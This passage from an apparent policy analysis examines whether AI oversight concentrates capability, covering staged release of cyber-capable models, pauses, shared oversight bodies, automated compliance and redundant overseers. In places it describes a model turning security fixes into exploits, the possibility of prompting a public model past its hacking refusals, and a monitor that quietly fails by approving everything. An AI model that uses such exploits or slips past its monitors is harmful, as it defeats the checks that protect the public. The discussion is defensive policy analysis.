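Some partners sell security products and compete with companies that were left out. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that advantage in this industry used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. A temporary head start can have lasting effects. If a security company's customers sign yearly contracts with end dates spread evenly through the year, about 37% of them would choose a supplier in the 136 days between the April launch and the August widening of access. If a quarter of those left for a rival with access to Mythos, the company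 would lose about 9% of its customers, and habit might keep many of them from coming back.

The August changes spread the benefits but may strengthen the same suppliers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company is helping partners build the model into tools that hospitals and utilities already use. Customers receive suggested repairs but can't ask the model for a way to attack. This is safer than direct access, and a small hospital gets good protection without its own expert, but it also has another reason to stay with an established supplier.

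Staged access can also strengthen the intelligence feedback loop, because a developer's own staff may use a model while outsiders wait. Korinek and Vipra suggest weakening the loop by giving outsiders quick access to the leading developers' best tools, which is the opposite of what Anthropic did. But they accept that safety may sometimes have to come before competition.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

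OpenAI planned to give more people access to GPT-6 Astra than to the model's full hacking abilities. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's own safety framework. On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities at first.

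Most customers therefore waited only days for Astra's help with writing or research, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview altogether. Withholding a single ability concentrates capability less than withholding a whole model, as long as the safeguards work. If users could use prompts to get the public version to hack, OpenAI would have to restrict that version more widely or accept the risk.

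### How soon did others catch up?

A comparable closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came out 16 days after the Mythos announcement, on 23 April according to Epoch AI's data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts both models' results that month among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. This doesn't show that the two are equal, but Anthropic's partners didn't have the only powerful new tool for long.

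Open-weight developers took longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer ones, a lag of four to seven months. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still well behind the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI placed the next version, GLM-5.3, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from that publication gives March or April, roughly when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But GLM-5.3 is older than the test result, so it may not have quite reached Mythos Preview's level.

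Attackers don't need the best model to do damage. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Working from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look.

In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If open-weight models keep trailing by six to seven months in hacking, they will match Astra's abilities around March or April 2027. Staged access seems to give defenders a head start of some months. It would concentrate hacking ability for longer only if the same organisations got each new model before anyone else had caught up with the last one.

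### When rivals agree to slow down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. Such coordination may need relief from antitrust law, which forbids agreements among competitors that restrain trade. An agreement to delay new models resembles an agreement among manufacturers to produce less.

American courts give little weight to good intentions in antitrust cases. A society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

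The case for relief is that no company wants to slow down alone. Suppose a three-month delay for safety testing costs a developer $4 billion if its rival carries on and takes its customers, but only $1 billion if both delay. Each might accept a $1 billion loss but not a $4 billion one. An agreement would then let both companies take a delay they think is wise.

Critics worry that developers could profit from slowing down. If two developers each cut their training budgets from $10 billion to $5 billion, and customers have nowhere else to go, each saves $5 billion without losing sales. From outside, this would look just like a pause for safety. Max von Thun's warning about a "safety cartel", mentioned earlier, applies most strongly here. Developers who meet to discuss pace could also reach quiet understandings about prices or hiring.

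Much depends on who decides when to slow down. Companies would have little room to choose a pace that suited their profits if an independent evaluator's findings triggered a pause, if a regulator had to approve it, and if it ended on a fixed date. A regulator could also order the pause, so the companies wouldn't need to agree with each other. But a government that acts too slowly would leave them with the problem that Amodei describes.

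An agreement among the leading companies to pause would not necessarily concentrate capability, because others could catch up if they were free to continue. But the leaders might ask the government to bind everyone else too, reasonably arguing that a pause achieves little if a rival overtakes them. Newcomers would then face rules written by the companies they hoped to challenge.

### One project or several?

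A government could go further and merge the leading developers into one national or Western project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence.

Supporters argue that a single project would end the race between Western companies, so nobody would cut corners to be first. It would have one set of weights to protect and could spend heavily on security. It could also combine the developers' budgets, so five companies that each spend $10 billion a year could fund one $50 billion effort. If spending tripled each year, the growth rate Korinek and Vipra describe, one developer would take about 17 months to go from $10 billion to $50 billion. The project could use the extra money to go faster, or keep the old pace and spend the other $40 billion on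 safety.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, considered a single Western project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good, though they are very unsure. Their main reason is that it would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor and be closely tied to one government, and the rest of the world might have less access to its best systems. They think several supposed benefits could go either way. The race with China might slow down if the West had a comfortable lead, or speed up if China saw the project as a threat. Security might improve, but a single project would be a bigger target, and a thief who got in would get everything.

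*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, adds that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be hard to hide and could provoke rivals into sabotage. The best counterargument is that a few private companies may already hold dangerous power, with less public control than a government project would have. This assumes that the courts and legislature can restrain the government's project. Control loss, discussed earlier, would also make it harder for the leaders of a very large organisation to know what it was doing.

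The single project is the only proposal here in which oversight would deliberately concentrate capability. Its supervisors would also have no other Western developer to compare it with, a position much like the FAA's with Boeing.

### Ways oversight can spread capability

Oversight can also work against concentration by slowing the leaders. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, which would shorten a four-month lead by about an eighth if followers kept their pace. But followers may slow down too, because they learn partly from what the leaders release.

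Pausing training shrinks a company's lead, while pausing release can concentrate capability within the company. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. If a company withholds a finished model but its staff keep using it, the public has less capability and the company loses little of its technical lead.

As described earlier, the main frontier duties apply only to the largest developers. Official reviews may also favour developers behind the frontier. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary review of hacking risks covers certain closed models but apparently no open-weight ones so far. A closed developer that waits for a review gives open-weight rivals time to catch up. That spreads capability but leaves a gap in oversight for open-weight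 models, which are the hardest to recall.

Trust may matter most in the long run. The OECD warns that worries about safety and cybersecurity could slow the adoption of AI. Oversight that people trust could bring in customers who now hold back, such as hospitals and courts. That would raise M in the earlier inequality and make room for more developers. But the new customers might still choose the most famous supplier, so trust helps smaller developers only if they too can prove their systems are safe. The OECD also expects that security worries could push customers towards companies that sell everything as a bundle.

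### Separating oversight from training costs

A fair test would compare two groups of developers with similar training costs and different oversight, before and after the rules changed. Economists call this a difference-in-differences comparison:

effect of oversight = change in the overseen group − change in the other group

One could compare the number of developers just above and just below a legal threshold, or compare areas of capability that face different restrictions. If training costs affect both groups in the same way, subtracting one group's result from the other's removes the effect of those costs.

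Hacking ability is a possible example of oversight concentrating capability, because companies began to restrict it in April 2026 while releasing most other abilities freely. Restrictions could hold followers back by keeping the best models' answers out of rivals' training data. Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking (six to seven months) than overall (four), but the hacking lag existed before the restrictions and appears to have shrunk since. AISI measured it at six to 10 months for earlier open-weight models and four to seven for GLM-5.2, while Epoch AI's overall lag grew from three months to four. If oversight were holding followers back, one would expect the hacking lag to grow relative to the overall lag.

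This is weak evidence, because the two organisations use different tests and GLM-5.2 appeared only two months after the restrictions began, too soon for the restrictions to have had much effect. Staged access can also distort the measurement, because an index can include a model only if the index's compilers have test results for it. If the best model stays private, the public lag will look shorter than it is.

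The timing also suggests that training costs are the main reason there are few leading developers. Chips and cloud services were already concentrated before the frontier laws, and the number of model developers grew while those laws were taking effect. Compliance also adds little to what a leading developer spends on AI (0.6% in the earlier FRONTIER Act example). Other forms of oversight, such as indefinitely delayed licences or a ban on open weights, could matter much more, but both have been too rare for their effects to be measured.

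The evidence about users is much clearer, because Anthropic offered one model in two versions. Fable 5 was broadly available with risky hacking work blocked, while Mythos 5 went only to approved users. Training costs can't explain this difference in access, because the training was the same. Running costs can't explain it either. Mythos Preview was listed at $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a newer version at $8, 68% less. Many more companies could afford the newer version, but Anthropic still offers it only to vetted organisations because it could be used for hacking and dangerous biology.

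Developers might have limited access to some customers even without any concern for safety. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. A developer with a scarce new product has commercial reasons to favour large customers, so oversight accounts only for the restriction beyond that.

Researchers could use the two waves of Project Glasswing to test whether early access changes markets. They could check whether, in the eight weeks between the waves, security companies that joined in April won customers from similar ones that joined in June. Companies that never joined would be a poorer comparison, because Anthropic chose its partners for their importance. But Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the organisations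 in the second wave, so outsiders would need its help to run the test.

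## Can oversight be shared without concentrating capability?

The fixed cost of oversight holds back small organisations only if each has to pay it alone. Competitors sometimes split the cost, and governments or donors sometimes pay it for everyone.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls it | Who may join |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, which inspects American nuclear plants | Plant owners, through dues | A board of chief executives and other senior executives | Plant owners; suppliers have a separate programme |
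| PhotoDNA, which recognises known images of child abuse | Microsoft helped develop the software; nonprofits run the databases | Microsoft licenses the software; the nonprofits decide what to list | Companies with a licence |
| GIFCT, which shares fingerprints of terrorist material | Technology companies | Mainly Meta, Microsoft and YouTube | Platforms that meet its membership criteria |
| ROOST, which offers free safety software | Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others | A nonprofit with its own board | Anyone |
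| Government testing of AI models | Taxpayers | Governments | Mostly leading developers, by agreement |

### Why reactor owners inspect each other

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). INPO monitors operating data from all the plants and inspects them with teams that include staff from other owners. The owners help develop the standards, but INPO has the final say, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Owners can also see how their reactors compare with the rest of the industry, an INPO executive says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

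Owners accept this scrutiny because an accident at one plant can hurt them all. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, for example, halted an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States. An older edition of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* counts 27 INPO members and gives this shared risk as their reason for supporting the organization. Suppose an accident at any plant would cost each of the 27 owners $2 billion, and inspections cut the yearly chance of an accident at each owner's plants by 0.1 percentage points. An owner would save an average of $2 million a year if it alone accepted inspection, and $54 million if all 27 did.

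Nuclear reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and over 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal (2010). INPO accounts for only part of this improvement, because deregulation and consolidation also raised output, as Davis and Wolfram found. But Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and linked its work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. An INPO executive says recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so safer operation can also save money.

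INPO keeps its reviews private. This probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also keeps the public from judging how good the reviews are. The NRC still relies on them. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything his own agency does, and he has cited the industry's safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections. The two bodies also jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). If the NRC cuts its own checks because INPO's are good, a fault that INPO misses is more likely to stay hidden.

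New companies are less keen to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. Some said it was too early to commit, and INPO developed its methods around much larger reactors. The commentator Devanney argues the big utilities control INPO and have little reason to welcome competitors. INPO has invited newcomers to an advisory committee, which may help. Membership could also become hard to refuse, since insurers consider INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

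AI developers face some of the same risk as the utilities, because a disaster at one developer could bring strict laws for all of them. But a smaller accident might simply send customers to a rival. Developers also have more to hide from each other, since a developer's training methods may be its main advantage, while a utility loses little by showing a visitor how it maintains a pump. A similar body for AI would probably need permanent inspectors instead of engineers on loan from competitors.

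### Shared lists of forbidden images

Online platforms use shared lists to detect known child abuse images. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed in 2009, turns an image into a digital fingerprint called a hash. Nonprofits keep databases of these hashes, and platforms compare the hashes of new uploads with them. A small platform can then block a known image without having to identify it first.

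*Driving industry impact*, a report by the Tech Coalition, an industry group that fights online child abuse, states that 37 of the group's 57 members used PhotoDNA in 2025. Many members run several matching tools, so one tool may recognise an altered copy that another misses. But if the tools use the same database, none will find an image that the database lacks.

A mistake in a shared list also spreads to everyone who uses the list. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit, wrongly added an album cover by the rock band Scorpions to its list of child abuse images. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users temporarily could not edit any page on the site. Douek (2020) presents this as an early warning in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, though she accepts that almost everyone agrees on what child abuse images are and how much harm they do.

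Terrorist material is harder to define, since a journalist may have good reason to show a clip from a propaganda video. Four large technology companies set up the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017, and its database held 408,000 distinct items by the end of 2024 (GIFCT, 2025). Douek calls such arrangements "content cartels" because platforms agree on what to remove without adequate outside oversight. When she wrote, only members knew what the database contained or who had added each item, and no independent body could audit it. If one platform mislabelled a video, the others were more likely to remove it too, and the person who posted it had trouble finding out whom to ask for a correction.

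Douek wants platforms to keep cooperating, because strict standards without shared tools would favour the largest companies. She cites the more than $100 million YouTube spent on its copyright technology, which no start-up could match. JustPaste.it, a site run by one man in Poland, became popular with supporters of the terrorist group ISIS. He had trouble moderating Arabic posts and might have had to remove them all. Joining GIFCT gave him a more precise way to find the propaganda. The shared tools helped a tiny company stay in business and protected its innocent users, though larger companies had set most of the rules.

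GIFCT has since become more open. It publishes yearly reports, and a human rights assessment recommended expanding its board beyond the founders, according to GIFCT (2025). Discord and Twitch won elected seats for 2026. But GIFCT's *Governance* page shows that Meta, Microsoft and YouTube have permanent seats and at most two seats are elected, so the three founders still have a majority.

Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), so who sets the rules now concerns AI developers too. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* warns that platforms are moving from sharing hashes to sharing usernames and web addresses, which increases the risk of misidentifying people. If AI developers shared a list of users they had banned, a wrong entry could cut someone off from every leading model. An independent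 appeals body would make such a list much safer.

### Free safety software

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) shares software and lets each platform set its own rules. It launched in February 2025 with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs*. Discord donated Osprey, a tool for detecting and investigating abuse. ROOST bought another, Coop, which sends suspicious posts to human reviewers and records their decisions. Anyone can download, run and change both tools.

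ROOST's *Coop 1.0* reports that one adopter with tens of millions of users estimates that its yearly spending on safety tools will fall by about 95%. But tools are only part of the cost. If a platform spends $100,000 a year on tools and $500,000 on reviewers, a 95% saving on tools reduces the total by only about 16%.

Free software leaves its donors with less power than a shared list does, because a platform could keep using its copy if Google or OpenAI withdrew. But somebody has to maintain the code. In May 2026 ROOST had not yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team and relied on contributions from others. François (2025) acknowledges in *ROOST in Review* that some urgently needed tools, especially for child safety, are still unavailable as open source.

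How well such tools work is also uncertain. According to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* page, Osprey handles over 50 million events a day, but this shows only that it can cope with the volume. In November 2026 ROOST announced research into the accuracy of tools that detect child abuse material. Accuracy matters even more for gpt-oss-safeguard, an AI model that ROOST and OpenAI released together. It judges content by whatever policy the user writes, but a weakness in the model could affect every company that uses it, even if their policies differ.

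### Testing at public expense

Governments can pay for testing and give everyone the results. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, do this for a few advanced models. They don't depend on developers' fees, and they can test open-weight models without the developer's help, as both did with GLM-5.2. The UK institute released Inspect, its software for running tests, as a free download in 2024, so smaller evaluators don't have to build their own.

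Like METR, the public institutes need developers' permission to test unreleased models. A government might also discourage its testers from criticising a company it wants to promote. The institutes have published useful comparisons of models, but nobody seems to have measured whether their work reduces harm.

Small deployers need tests of a more ordinary kind. A government could spend $3 million on a set of medical appointments, recorded with the patients' consent and covering many accents, with a carefully checked note for each. If 10,000 clinics shared the set, it would cost $300 per clinic. The government would have to keep the recordings secret, or developers could train their models to do well on them. Each clinic would still need to check some of its own notes for local problems.

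### Automating compliance

AI itself could reduce the cost of following the law. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, that AI agents will be able to do many of the tasks that AI laws require, including testing other models, searching for security flaws, tracking changes in the law, writing reports and training staff. They could do much less to lower the cost of guarding a data centre or running tests that require people, and they can't shorten a waiting period fixed by law.

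O'Keefe and Frazier generally stand on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, but both support a device they call an automatability trigger. A legislature would pass a safety law that takes effect only once software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would apply to models whose training used more than $10 million of computing power. The law would start only after an official had found an automated test that:

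- wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- costs at most $10,000 per model;
- is available to every regulated company on fair terms;
- gives a summary that people can easily interpret.

The difference could be large for a small developer. If experts charge $500,000 to test a model by hand, the test adds 5% to a $10 million training bill and 0.05% to a $1 billion one. If the test costs $10,000, it adds 0.1% and 0.001%. The small developer still pays a hundred times as much relative to its training bill, but the amount is too small to keep it out of the market. Revenue thresholds exempt small companies from the rules, whereas a trigger would cap the cost for everyone, so the law could also cover a small company with a dangerous model.

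The error limits would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, an official would need to see it catch about 300 in a row. Nobody has 300 different models of this kind, and making them would be dangerous.

A trigger can also fire too late. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that if dangerous models arrive two years before the automated test, the law has no effect during those years. They expect the prospect of a market to encourage companies to build the test, and they suggest subsidies and early access to restricted models for those that try. But the large developers best able to build the test may have little reason to hurry, because the law can't bind them until the test exists.

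The regulator would need to automate too. Suppose an agency has 20 staff who each work 1,800 hours a year, and companies send it 2,000 reports in that time. The staff can spend 18 hours on each report. If AI makes reports almost free to write and the number rises to 20,000, they have less than two hours for each. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that a regulator's AI could compare many versions of a proposed rule and answer companies' questions almost instantly. Quick answers would help small firms most, since they can't afford a lawyer for every question.

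Much could go wrong if companies and regulators both used AI systems. A company might give its software incomplete information to obtain a clean report. The company and the regulator might use the same underlying model, so neither would notice the model's mistakes. A criminal could use the automated pathogen test to train a model to be more dangerous. If only one supplier sold an approved tool, it could charge so much that small firms lost the benefit. To avoid this, O'Keefe and Frazier suggest approving tools only when several suppliers offer them.

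They also suggest legal protection, such as fewer inspections, for companies that use an approved tool properly. This would attract small firms, but it would also give every company a reason to stop looking for faults once the tool had found none. Regulators could limit the protection to faults that the company had no other way of knowing about.

### One faulty update

An update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, showed on 19 July 2024 how far a fault in a shared tool can spread. The company's Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack and runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error can crash the whole machine. The update, sent to customers that morning, was a small file describing new attack techniques. It made Falcon look for a 21st input when it had received only 20, so Falcon read from the wrong part of memory and crashed Windows.

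CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then 8.5 million machines had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Many couldn't restart properly, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. Less than 1% of Windows machines were affected, but many belonged to organisations that other people relied on. A shared overseer could therefore do much more damage than its market share suggests.

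CrowdStrike promised to test such files more thoroughly, send them out in stages and let customers choose when to receive them. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of those 8.5 million machines first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. But sending updates in stages also delays protection, because an update that describes a new attack can't protect a machine until it arrives. Microsoft also began changing Windows so that security software can run outside the kernel.

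A company that supplies an AI monitor to many customers could release updates in the same way. It would need to check more carefully for problems between stages, because a crashed computer is obvious, while a monitor that has started to approve everything may seem to be working well. It could test each new version on a set of planted faults before sending it to more customers.

### When a second overseer is worth paying for

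Splitting oversight among a few competing services can keep most of the saving from sharing. In the first section's example, 100 organisations with separate oversight spent $510 million a year, and one shared service cost $15 million. Three competing services, each handling a third of the tasks, would cost $25 million in total and keep 98% of the saving. A faulty update at one of them would affect a third of the tasks instead of all of them.

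Catching faults that one service misses would require a second check of each task. Having two services check every task would cost $30 million, still far below $510 million.

An overseer doing deep evaluations of advanced models might cost $5 million a year, the sum METR sought for one area of its work. In the table, each overseer misses 10% of faults. The third column represents shared errors in a simple way, by assuming that no overseer can detect half of the missed faults. The last column shows how much harm the faults would have to cause each year, if nobody checked, for adding that overseer to pay for itself.

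| Overseers | Faults missed if errors are independent | Faults missed if 5% are invisible to all | Yearly harm that justifies the last overseer, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | $5.6 million |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | $106 million |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | $2 billion |

A second overseer is easily worth $5 million where faults could cause a catastrophe, and a third may be too. But if the harm is $1 billion a year, a third overseer prevents only about $2.5 million of it, while halving the shared blind spot prevents about $22 million. Two overseers with different methods, data and funders are therefore better than three that use the same test software. They should also use different suppliers for their test environments, since a shared supplier may have been a problem in the Irregular incidents.

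A third overseer can be more useful for settling disagreements. Suppose each overseer also wrongly blocks 2% of safe models, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Safe models blocked | Unsafe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 2% | 10% |
| Either of two can block | 4% | 1% |
| Two of three must agree to block | 0.1% | 2.8% |

The best rule depends on whether wrongly approving a model or wrongly delaying it would do more harm. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, it is safest to let either of two overseers block it. Letting a majority of three overseers decide suits an ordinary product better, because it avoids most wrongful delays, which do the most harm to a small developer with only one model to sell.

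As with registration fees under the FRONTIER Act, a flat fee for a second opinion would burden the smallest developers most. A clearinghouse could avoid this by charging developers in proportion to their spending.
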